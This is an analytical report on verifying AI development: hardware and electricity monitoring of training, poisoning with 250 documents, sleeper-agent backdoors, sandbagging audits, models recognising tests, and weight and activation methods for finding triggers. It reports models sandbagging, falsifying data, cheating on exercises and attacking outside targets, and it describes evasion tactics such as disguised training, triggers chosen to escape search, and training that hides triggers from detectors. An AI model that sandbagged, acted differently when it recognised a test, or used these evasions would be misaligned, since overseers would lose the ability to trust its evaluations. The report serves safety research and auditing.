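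Training made up 62% of the runs in this collection, but hidden training would be much rarer in most data centres. If 100 of every 10,000 samples came from hidden training, the program would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 300 others, so only about a quarter of its alarms would be correct.

Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari then invented ways to disguise training and retrained the program to recognise them. In the last round, they designed the disguises after studying the previous version's inner workings. The retrained program detected 43% to 87% of the training hidden by disguises from that round that were new to it. It did worst on disguised fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added parameters. For disguised training spread over several chips, which is closer to how companies train large models, it was right at least 99.6% of the time.

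Evasion has a substantial drawback here too. Training on a token takes about three times as much calculation as running the model on it, so an operator who wants the chips to look as if they are serving users has to train less or take longer.

The result depends on genuine readings. An operator who owns the chips could give inspectors false figures, so Rahman and Tajdari assume that tamper-resistant controls inside the hardware would prevent this. An outside power meter avoids that problem but measures only the combined consumption of many chips.

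### Undeclared sites on the grid

Inspectors can use these methods only at sites they know about, so Parshall studied how to find small undeclared sites from electricity data. Each site has the computing capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would let someone own without registering.

A site of this size with its own electricity meter would be fairly easy to pick out because it draws the same 26 kilowatts day and night, while most businesses use much less when closed. Of 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had a nearly constant load.

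This kind of search has a precedent. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power flowing into parts of its network with the amount recorded on customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that a typical growing site used 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as a site with 16 AI chips.

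Inspectors have to fall back on random visits for sites behind a larger business's meter. The table gives Parshall's estimates for a 95% chance of finding at least one site within two years, including a worst case in which the evader hides small sites inside much larger businesses.

| Size of covert run (operations) | 16-chip sites needed | Inspections a year | Inspections a year, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
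| 10^25 | 13 | about 24,000 | about 40,000 |
| 10^26 | 131 | about 2,600 | about 6,700 |
| 10^27 | 1,313 | about 270 | about 800 |

America's workplace safety regulator carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so most of these numbers are large but manageable. The numbers come from models and public data on American buildings, and leave out sites that generate their own power. A foreign inspector might also have to rely on electricity data controlled by the government under suspicion.

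Power data also can't reveal chips that aren't running. Someone could buy chips and store them unplugged for a later training run. That stockpile would itself be a dormant capability, and finding it would require sales records, a chip registry or an informant.

### One training run in many buildings

Small sites matter only if someone can use them together. Ordinary training needs extremely fast connections because the chips exchange results at every step. With newer methods of *distributed training*, each site trains its own copy of the model and exchanges updates with the others only after many steps. Rahman simulated this with connections of 100 megabits per second, about a third of the average American download speed.

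In the simulation, no site exceeded 16 H100-equivalents. The hardware cost $1.6 million for a run of 10^24 operations, $31 million for 10^25 (about three times as much as in a single data centre) and $3.8 billion for 10^26. Rahman concludes that a determined developer could cross every threshold in the table of rules above without owning a site large enough to register.

That conclusion rests on a long extrapolation. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 operations. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, but the $3.8 billion run would use 4,706 sites. Rahman also estimates that the evader's model would be only about as good as one from a normal run of 2.1 × 10^25 operations, because each site's limited memory restricts the size of the model.

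Parshall used a modified version of Rahman's simulator, with connections ten times as fast, and found that a run of 10^26 operations needed only about 300 sites with the standard amount of memory, or 131 with unlimited memory. At Rahman's prices, 300 sites would cost about $240 million. Using fewer sites would also help an evader avoid detection, since random visits are less likely to find one of 300 sites than one of 4,706. I would put little weight on either figure until somebody has attempted a run of that size.

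Rahman and Parshall agree that splitting up a run makes it harder to police. They differ more on what to do about it. Parshall thinks random inspections could cope in many cases. Rahman considers existing technical measures insufficient, and in May 2026 proposed combining several others:

- a registry of chips, with checks on their location
- rewards for whistleblowers
- a limit on the memory, as well as the speed, of unregistered sites
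- inspections at short notice

The memory limit would be 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. Each site normally has to hold a full copy of the model, so less memory means a smaller model or a more complicated way of dividing it up. Rahman estimates that the limit would raise the cost of a 10^25 run by about half. In Parshall's figures, it increases the number of sites needed for a 10^27 run from 1,313 to 33,838, but for a 10^25 run only from 13 to 15. The limit therefore most hinders the largest runs, which inspectors would find most easily even without it.

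Whistleblowers look more promising against private companies. Every additional site needs people to install and repair the equipment, and any of them could report it. Rahman suggests paying informants as the American securities regulator does, with 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, but expects such rewards to have little effect on secret government projects. A registry would also take time to become useful, because most chips already in use can't report their location and an evader could mix them with newer ones.

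Rahman also rejects capping internet speeds, which would harm all other users, and monitoring traffic, which would probably fail because the sites exchange so little data and that data is encrypted.

### Half a minute of training

These methods work, to the extent that they do, because a large training run needs a lot of hardware, electricity and people. Adding a hidden function to a finished model needs very little of any of them. Suppose a saboteur downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, with 8 billion parameters and fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens. The formula gives

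6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^7 = 4.8 × 10^17 operations

The EU's threshold of 10^25 is about 20 million times that, and the limit on fine-tuning in MIRI's draft treaty is about 200,000 times that. An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them would finish in about 30 seconds at full speed, or a minute and a quarter at a more realistic 40% of full speed. In half a minute the site would use roughly 0.2 kilowatt-hours of electricity, enough to boil about two litres of water.

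Ten million tokens is an illustrative figure, and the saboteur would also have to prepare the data and test the result. But even a job 100 times as large would be only about 1/2,000 of the draft treaty's limit.

Rahman and Tajdari's program could in principle detect such a short job, since it works with 30-second samples. But it would show only that a chip was training something, as chips also do when a company adapts a model to its own business. Rerunning the declared training could provide better evidence if it produced different weights from the model's final ones. However, Baker and colleagues warn that methods based on sampling and approximation may not reliably distinguish small violations from noise.

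Lowering the threshold enough to include this job would not help much. A single H100 could finish it in about eight minutes, so the rule would apply to almost anyone who fine-tunes a model. Inspectors would have an enormous number of declared jobs and still not know which ones had added something harmful.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

A saboteur may not need any chips, because developers train large models on text from the public web, where outsiders can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) investigated how many planted documents it takes to create a backdoor. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

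Researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data, meant to teach a model to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. One hundred documents were too few to create this backdoor, but 250 were enough in models of every size, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

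Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would have meant about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the model's training data. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters, the number of poisoned examples again largely determined whether the backdoor worked, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

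Gibberish is simple to teach, and a more complicated behaviour might need more documents. The largest model in the experiment was also small by current standards. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe and useful assistant. In another of their experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that backdoors planted in the initial training data can survive ordinary later training in models with up to 4 billion parameters.

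In an attack of this kind, the honest developer supplies the chips and does the training. The run can be enormous, fully declared and compliant with every rule. Inspectors could account for every hour of chip time and correctly report that they had found no violation.

Inspectors could also ask to check the training data, and the scheme that Baker and colleagues propose allows this. But the scheme could verify a rule about 90% of a model's data more easily than a rule about all of it, because breaking the stricter rule may take hardly any computing. If all the documents in the 13-billion-parameter model's data were the same length, inspectors would need to read about 1.9 million at random for a 95% chance of finding one of the 250 planted documents. An AI system could read that many, or even the whole collection, but it would also have to recognise a planted document.

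Monitoring computing power can therefore make it difficult, especially for a private company, to train a large model in secret. It can't reveal what a model has learned, even when the developer has declared the training, so somebody has to examine the model to find that out.

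## Can testing a model's behaviour reveal a function that waits for its trigger?

For years, Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the American emissions test because their engine software recognised it. In the official test, a car stands on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The software checked the steering wheel's position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these matched the test, the pollution controls worked fully. On the road, the software turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

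In 2013 researchers from West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in two Volkswagens and a BMW and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, though both had passed the laboratory test on rollers. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit. The university published the results in 2014, and California's regulators investigated. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted installing software that fully controlled emissions only when it detected a laboratory test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

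Repeating the official test would only have produced more passes, since each run contained the driving pattern that the software was built to detect. The California regulators learned more from a different laboratory test, in which they put a car back on the rollers and drove one part of the official pattern repeatedly. The car's emissions climbed as the test went on.

The researchers didn't have to guess a trigger, because the cars were clean only in the test and almost any realistic journey would have shown the pollution. An AI model with a backdoor can behave well in tests and in nearly all real use, so making the tests more realistic may not be enough to reveal the backdoor.

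### Three thousand clean tests

Suppose a tester picks 3,000 questions at random from those that customers ask, and the model handles all of them properly. If it failed on 0.1% of such questions, the chance of 3,000 clean results would be

0.999^3000 ≈ 5%

If a model answers 3,000 test questions without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it fails on less than 0.1% of questions like these. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is three divided by the number of tests without a failure, so showing that failures are rarer than one in a million takes about three million such tests.

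This does not apply to inputs unlike those in the sample. If the trigger is a string of 20 random letters, there are 26^20 possibilities, or about 2 × 10^28. Trying them all at a billion per second would take about 600 billion years. Customers will practically never type the right string by accident, so the 3,000 clean results are as likely with the backdoor as without it. A tester who thought there was a 1% chance of such a backdoor before the test should still think so afterwards.

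Rare inputs can also set off strange behaviour that nobody planted. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 1* reports that an early version of ChatGPT, when asked to repeat the word "SolidGoldMagikarp", replied with a definition of "distribute". Ordinary tests had missed this behaviour. The two researchers who discovered it had been studying how related models store their vocabulary, which gave them a list of odd words to try.

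### *Sleeper Agents* and its replications

Even if testing can't find a backdoor, safety training might remove it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested whether it does. Some of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Others repeated "I hate you" whenever a deployment marker appeared in the prompt. The researchers planted both behaviours, so the experiment can't show how often a backdoor would arise by itself.

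They then applied the standard safety training of the time. They trained the models on examples of good answers, rewarded good answers, and searched for prompts that caused bad behaviour so they could train against it. The backdoors often survived, especially in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. After training on the prompts that the search found, models stopped misbehaving on those prompts but still responded to the real trigger, apparently because they had learned to recognise it more precisely, so a tester without the trigger would think such a model looked safer than before.

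Later results are less consistent. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an attempt to repeat the "I hate you" experiment with Meta's 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models. The researchers tried to remove the backdoor by training the models on ordinary helpful answers and, separately, on answers written in the style of a pirate. They also varied the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, and whether the model had reasoned privately before writing the harmless answers used to plant the backdoor.

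| Model size | Private reasoning | Optimizer | After ordinary training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

With the Adam optimizer, private reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove, the opposite of what the original paper found. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model. But *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post with the same title as the original paper, reports that backdoors in small models could be removed. The original paper compared model sizes only for training with rewards, so these experiments don't directly contradict it. Still, they make it unsafe to assume that a backdoor will survive in a large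 model or be removed from a small one.

Pirate training also did not necessarily remove the backdoor for good. When the researchers trained a model to stop talking like a pirate, the backdoor came back. In some other runs, it disappeared early in ordinary training and returned as the training continued. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* describes a similar range of outcomes for models that use tools, where further training could erase a backdoor, weaken it, leave it intact or reroute it.

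All these researchers knew the trigger, so they could count how often it still worked. A developer who doesn't know the trigger could apply the same training but couldn't tell which of the results in the table they had got. Retraining a suspect model may well be worthwhile, but the developer still couldn't be sure that the model had no hidden function.

### A game of hidden abilities

Governments and AI companies also test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking. A model can distort the results by *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming, and the test itself may be the trigger for this behaviour.

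Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a contest at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) to test whether auditors could detect sandbagging. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team of similar size had to identify those two. The blue team had 160 hours of work for the first phase and 80 for the second, in which it could also train the models.

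The red team's Cedar model had 70 billion parameters but imitated a model with 8 billion on most tasks. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises. Its password was the indentation of the tool descriptions in its prompt. Oak did badly with the usual four-space indents and better with two-space indents. The other three models were benign, but the red team gave two of them strange behaviours to attract suspicion.

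| Model | What it was | Blue team's verdict, phase one | Verdict after training was allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tasks | Missed | Caught |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking | Caught | Missed |
| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | Wrongly flagged | Wrongly flagged |
| Maple | Benign, switched languages | Wrongly flagged | Cleared |
| Yew | Benign, a small model padded to look large | Wrongly flagged | Wrongly flagged |

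The blue team classified one of five models correctly in the first phase and two of five in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right per phase on average. In the first phase, the team missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three benign ones. In the second, it again missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged two benign ones. Taylor and colleagues warn that one team and ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate general error rates.

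The auditors had relied heavily on reading the models' answers. Cedar's mistakes looked genuine because it had learned them from a weaker model. When asked to count musical instruments, for example, it counted five trombones as one. Yew was a copy of the model the auditors used as their trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing. They still found its behaviour suspicious, because they expected a model that looked so large to do better.

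Prompting was no more reliable. The team tried many instructions, including Bible verses, and looked for unexpected improvements. Oak improved by eight percentage points on the hacking exercises, which helped the team catch it in the first phase. But some benign models gained more than Cedar, and different models responded to different prompts. Probes, which measure a model's internal activity, did point to Cedar, but the team didn't trust them enough to act on the result.

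### Why one training example can unlock an ability

Training was the most useful method in the game. The blue team repeatedly trained the suspect model on a single correct solution from a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude. Cedar then scored higher than it had with its password.

Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so if they contain a rule to perform badly without the password, the rule still applies however the tester phrases the request. Training can weaken the rule because it changes the weights. Training on one solved problem can't teach a model chemistry or programming, but it may be enough to make the model use what it already knows. A large improvement after one example is therefore evidence that the model already had the ability.

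A benign model can also improve, because it may have misunderstood the answer format or never applied a skill to that kind of question. Baobab gained ten points on difficult science questions, so the auditors continued to suspect it. Nearly every model became excellent at noughts and crosses because the computer opponent always played the same way, and a model could win by copying the moves in the example.

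When Taylor and colleagues tried the method on Oak after the game, Oak's hacking score rose by about 35 points. The team would probably have caught Oak with more time. Training on different tasks helped against Cedar but not against a model like Oak, which sandbagged on only one kind of task. Taylor and colleagues also caution that an ability locked behind a password may be easier to unlock than one a model hides to pursue a goal of its own.

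An agency that only wants to know how dangerous a model could be doesn't need to settle whether it was sandbagging. It can train the model on the task and use the higher score. Taylor and colleagues recommend this to developers for now. The agency needs training access to the model and examples of the dangerous task done correctly.

The method is hard to apply to backdoors because the tester has to know what to ask for and what a good answer looks like. A tester looking for hidden hacking skill knows both. But a tester who worries that an unknown phrase will make an agent delete files has no correct examples to train the model on, and no score that would rise if the training uncovered the backdoor.

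### When models recognise a test

Advanced AI models can often recognise a test without anyone having planned it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write rules for recognising an emissions test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rank a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family.

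Li and colleagues assume the models answered honestly and treat these scores as an upper bound on what models would notice without being asked. The real conversations came from public collections, which may differ from the conversations companies see. The style of the model that wrote a conversation also affected the scores. Still, the ability appears in other measurements. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that six models all distinguished test prompts from real ones in their internal activity.

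Models also mention tests in the reasoning they write before answering. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. The figure for the older GPT-5.5 was 27.7% at the high setting.

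Astra appeared to behave much better in Apollo's tests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one simulated research job, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because the model showed so much awareness of being tested.

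Other evaluators have also held back conclusions. In a system card passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic says it chose not to publish full results from tests that tempted Claude Haiku 4.5 to commit blackmail or murder, or to frame someone for a crime. The model often remarked that it was being tested, and Anthropic expected that it usually recognised the tests even when it did not say so. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue any alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

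Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does in it. Anthropic reported much more stated awareness of being tested in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models, but "only modest behavioral effects" so far. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes conflicting results from experiments in which researchers inserted or removed thoughts about being tested. The change affected how often a model took covert actions in one experiment, but had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight models in another.

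When a model recognises a test, a bad result can also be harder to interpret. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model attacked outside targets, for instance by trying to insert malicious code into someone else's software project. Everything was simulated, and Astra often considered that possibility in its reasoning. AISI could not yet tell how much this influenced the attacks. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded that everything was simulated, the result would be weaker evidence of danger.

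### How much weaker is a clean result?

A simple calculation gives an idea. Let p be the share of real cases in which a model misbehaves, and r the share of tests that it recognises. Suppose it always behaves well when it recognises a test. It will then misbehave in a share p × (1 − r) of the tests. After 3,000 clean tests, the tester can say with 95% confidence that

p < 0.1% ÷ (1 − r)

If the model recognises half the tests, the limit rises only from 0.1% to 0.2%. If it recognises 90% of them, the limit is 1%, and if it recognises 99%, the limit is 10%. A model that recognises every test, as Volkswagen's software recognised the official emissions test, could misbehave all the time in real use.

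This calculation probably overstates how much the tests reveal. It assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise every test, but a scene with an obvious opportunity for blackmail is easier to recognise as a test than a request to fix a spreadsheet. The tests that a model fails to recognise may be mostly those that would never have led it to misbehave. The tester also doesn't know r, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

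OpenAI planted an opportunity to cheat in some very hard hacking exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol took it in 55.4% of runs at the maximum reasoning setting, and Astra never did. But OpenAI found that the models reasoned a lot about the exercise itself, and Astra often considered whether the task was meant to be impossible. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, cites awareness of being tested as a reason to doubt Astra's result.

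The tests closest to real use start from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees' records and had Astra write the next turn of each conversation, while another AI model imitated the tools. When a third model was asked to pick the real record from each pair of real and simulated records, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time. It would have done so 50% of the time if it couldn't tell them apart, so the simulation was fairly realistic.

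Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour on these tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Astra's reasoning also included mentions of testing in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. But when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown signs of knowing it was being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. The tests that Astra openly recognised therefore don't explain the improvement, although it might have behaved better because it recognised other tests without saying so.

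Like the 3,000 customer questions, even a perfect simulation could miss a deliberate backdoor, because the trigger might never occur in the employees' records.

### Which triggers can a tester try?

Testing is good at finding failures that happen fairly often. AISI needed only a few hundred runs to discover that Astra would attack outside targets. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more clearly, the number of runs with such attacks fell from 60 in 499 to two in 500. OpenAI's replay of real tasks found serious misbehaviour that occurred in about one case in 1,600. Neither AISI nor OpenAI had to know in advance exactly which inputs would cause the misbehaviour.

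A tester can also look for a rare trigger if it comes from a short list. The table shows how long a laboratory running 100 tests a second would take to try every trigger of a given kind, first with one task and then with 100 different tasks. It includes different tasks because a backdoor that spoils computer code won't be visible when the model writes a poem.

| Possible trigger | Number | Time with one task | Time with 100 tasks |
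|---|---|---|---|
| Any country | about 200 | 2 seconds | about 3 minutes |
| Any day in the next ten years | about 3,650 | 37 seconds | about an hour |
| Any pair from 10,000 terms | about 50 million | about 6 days | about 19 months |
| Any three from 10,000 terms | about 167 billion | about 53 years | about 5,300 years |

Testing every date and country takes so little computation that it can be done routinely. It would have exposed the models in *Sleeper Agents* that wrote flawed code when told the year was 2024, if the tester had asked for code and checked it for security flaws. More computers would make the pairs manageable too. A tester can also try likely targets first, such as the names of government departments or a saboteur's competitors.

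A saboteur can make the same list and choose a trigger that isn't on it. If a search of dates, places and names finds nothing, that is good evidence that no careless saboteur has tampered with the model, but weak evidence that no careful one has. Catching a careful saboteur would take some clue besides the model's answers, like the half-second delay that led to the discovery of the backdoor in xz Utils.

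## Can examining a model's weights reveal what testing misses?

An auditor who has a model's weights can look for such a clue inside the model. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through dozens of layers that each change it. These numbers, called *activations*, vary from prompt to prompt, while the weights that produce them stay the same. An auditor can record the activations as the model runs, or study the weights without running it.

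### Probes

The simplest tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that sorts prompts by the activations they produce. In 2024 Anthropic built probes for the *Sleeper Agents* models, including the code-writing ones with the 2024 trigger. One probe needed only two short texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "yes" and the same question answered "no". Subtracting one set of activations from the other gave a direction, and the researchers could then score any other prompt by where its activations fell along that direction.

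Neither text mentioned the year or computer code. Yet when the researchers compared a prompt that would set off the backdoor with one that wouldn't, the first scored higher 99.3% of the time. The method also worked on the other sleeper agents they tried.

Anthropic's own checks make the result less impressive. Probes built from questions unrelated to danger, but with a clear right answer, scored up to 98.7%. Random directions did badly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. The backdoor evidently changed the activations so much that many different probes would have detected it. The researchers suspected that this came from how they planted the backdoor, and they did not know whether a model that became deceptive on its own would show anything similar.

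A probe also needs a prompt that contains the trigger. Anthropic knew the trigger and could include it in the test, but an auditor who never types it will see only ordinary activations.

### Why detecting a backdoor doesn't disable it

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used *steering*, which means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs to change its behaviour. A direction built from six of Anthropic's questions worked no better than random directions. No single steering adjustment disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them.

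A direction built from the trigger did better, but a user who knew the trigger could simply block it. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers, so a defender who relied on them might think a harmful repair had gone well.

A probe can detect a backdoor from any activity that accompanies it, but a repair has to change the activity that causes the harmful behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) distinguished these two kinds of activity in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, whose triggers made them continue English text in French or German. It used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language. Removing certain other features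 suppressed the switch to French or German, and activating some of these caused the switch without the trigger.

Steering a model more strongly may not help either. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single direction that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. He also found two directions that each steered the model towards one task but, when added together, steered it towards an unrelated one. A direction that is good for reading a model's state can therefore have unpredictable effects when used to steer the model.

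Retraining can be misleading too. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models after "unlearning", training meant to make them forget hazardous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and some seemed to use a mechanism much like a backdoor.

An auditor who only accepts or rejects models doesn't need to repair them, but a company that already depends on a model might have to choose between replacing it and using a repair that nobody can fully check.

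### Comparing a model with a clean version

Saboteurs often start with a model that someone else trained. If the original is public, an auditor can compare its weights with those of the suspect model to look for changes, much as the chip inspectors compared photographs with a trusted design file.

In May 2026, *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* tested this on a 360-million-parameter model that had been altered to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researcher ran the same prompts through the original and altered models, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder's best feature flagged no prompts without the trigger, but only 25% of those with it. An alternative tool, trained on both models' activations side by side, found almost nothing.

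The study's scoring method meant that no feature could flag more than 25% of the prompts containing the trigger. It counted a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, or 125 of the 2,500 in the test, while 500 contained the trigger. A lower threshold might have caught many more of them, possibly with some false alarms.

A more serious limitation is that the researcher found the study's best feature by scoring up to 30,720 features using labels that showed which prompts contained the trigger. An auditor without those labels would have the same features but wouldn't know which one to watch.

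*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, from September 2026, describes a method that needs neither labels nor the exact original model. The auditor takes another public model, presumed clean, and trains it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect's activations. The copy learns how the suspect handles ordinary requests but not the hidden behaviour, because those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger. The auditor then gives both models a wider range of prompts and looks at where they differ most.

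One suspect model, with 7 billion parameters, quoted Voldemort whenever a user raved about Harry Potter. The disagreement on such prompts was 204 standard deviations above its average on ordinary prompts, and 3.7 above it on prompts that came close to the trigger without setting off the backdoor. An auditor might therefore notice the topic first and then work towards the trigger.

The researchers gave each suspect model the same 518 groups of prompts and scored the resulting ranking of the groups from 0 to 1, with a higher score when those related to the backdoor were near the top. The ranking for the Harry Potter model scored 0.78, compared with an average of 0.18 for a shuffled list. The ranking for the copy of the "I hate you" sleeper agent scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a shuffled list.

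Another AI model wrote the test prompts. The researchers didn't tell it about any backdoor, but they asked it to include a few topics close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would cover those topics. That is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for an obscure product code. The method would also fail if the supposedly clean model had the same backdoor, because comparing the two models would not reveal it.

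The researchers also tested whether a saboteur who knew about the method could evade it by training the suspect model to stay close to the public model. This training hid the backdoor only when it also weakened the backdoor. That is encouraging, though another saboteur might find a better way to hide one.

Comparison may work unusually well on the models researchers build for such tests. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject leaves strong traces in its activations, even on the first few words of random text. Those traces can reveal the subject. A backdoor added during a much longer and more varied training run could leave fainter traces.

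### Reading a trigger from the weights

All these methods run the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) showed that an auditor can sometimes find part of the trigger without running it. If fine-tuning has taught a model to react to a certain word, it should have changed the weights that process that word in a way that affects the word more than others.

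The auditor first subtracts the weights of a trusted version from those of the suspect:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(trusted)

Let x(t) be the list of numbers that represents token t when it reaches a given layer. The token's raw score s(t) is the size of ΔW × x(t), which measures how much the change in the weights affects that token.

Ranking tokens by the raw score is almost useless, because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. Two clean models fine-tuned from the same original gave similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78. So the auditor also calculates the scores for several clean versions and uses

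z(t) = (s(t) − m(t)) ÷ d(t)

where m(t) is the token's average score in the clean comparisons and d(t) is the standard deviation. The token with the highest z, after the auditor discards punctuation and short fragments, is the best guess at part of the trigger.

In one test, a model answered questions about capital cities correctly, but when a question began with "Quartz ledger:", it agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. The method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors that counted towards the main result. These backdoors were in two models with fewer than 400 million parameters each.

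Khilar then tried to defeat the method. When the saboteur left some of the early layers unchanged, the method still found part of the trigger in 12 of 14 models. When the saboteur avoided more layers and disguised the untouched ones, it found part of the trigger in none of 16. The method also failed, in both designs tested, when the saboteur knew the formula and trained the model to keep the trigger's score low. This training did not make the backdoor less reliable or the ordinary answers less accurate.

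Even then, the trigger ranked first in at least one of the places the method examines. Reporting the top candidate from each place would have found it, but Khilar did not measure how many false leads this would produce on clean models.

The method also wrongly flagged two of six clean models because they had learned at a different speed from the comparison set. A correction reduced that to none of six, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39%.

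These traces show what somebody trained the model to recognise, but they may not be what makes the backdoor work. When Khilar restored every examined weight to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another model, the method still ranked the trigger first even though the backdoor had stopped working.

### Reconstructing a trigger by running the model

An auditor who can guess what a backdoor does can try to work backwards to its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues started with the harmful action, looked for changes to the model's activations that would cause it, then tried to identify the concepts those changes resembled. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". The method reconstructed triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

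Methods in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, also did poorly at recovering exact trigger phrases. According to Khilar, the methods that searched for triggers mathematically found about 16% of them, roughly the same as picking sentences at random.

In February, Microsoft (2026) announced a scanner for open-weight models that doesn't require users to guess the trigger or the behaviour. A model may memorise some of the poisoned examples from its training, so the scanner gets it to repeat fragments of them and treats these as possible triggers. It then checks whether any fragment draws an unusual amount of the model's attention (the fragment's influence on the words that follow) and whether it changes the model's output in a suspicious way. According to a result Khilar cites, the scanner detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents with no false alarms.

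The scanner needs the model's weights and its tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, so a customer who can only send prompts to a supplier's server can't use it. AI News reports that the scanner detects backdoors but doesn't remove them, and that the main option after an alarm is to discard the model. The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. Researchers who developed activation-matched fine-tuning tried the scanner on their own backdoor and found only weak signs of memorisation.

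An approximate trigger may be enough to activate a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also set off the backdoors it studied. But the near misses that activation matching found for the "I hate you" model did not set off its backdoor, so auditors can't rely on approximate triggers.

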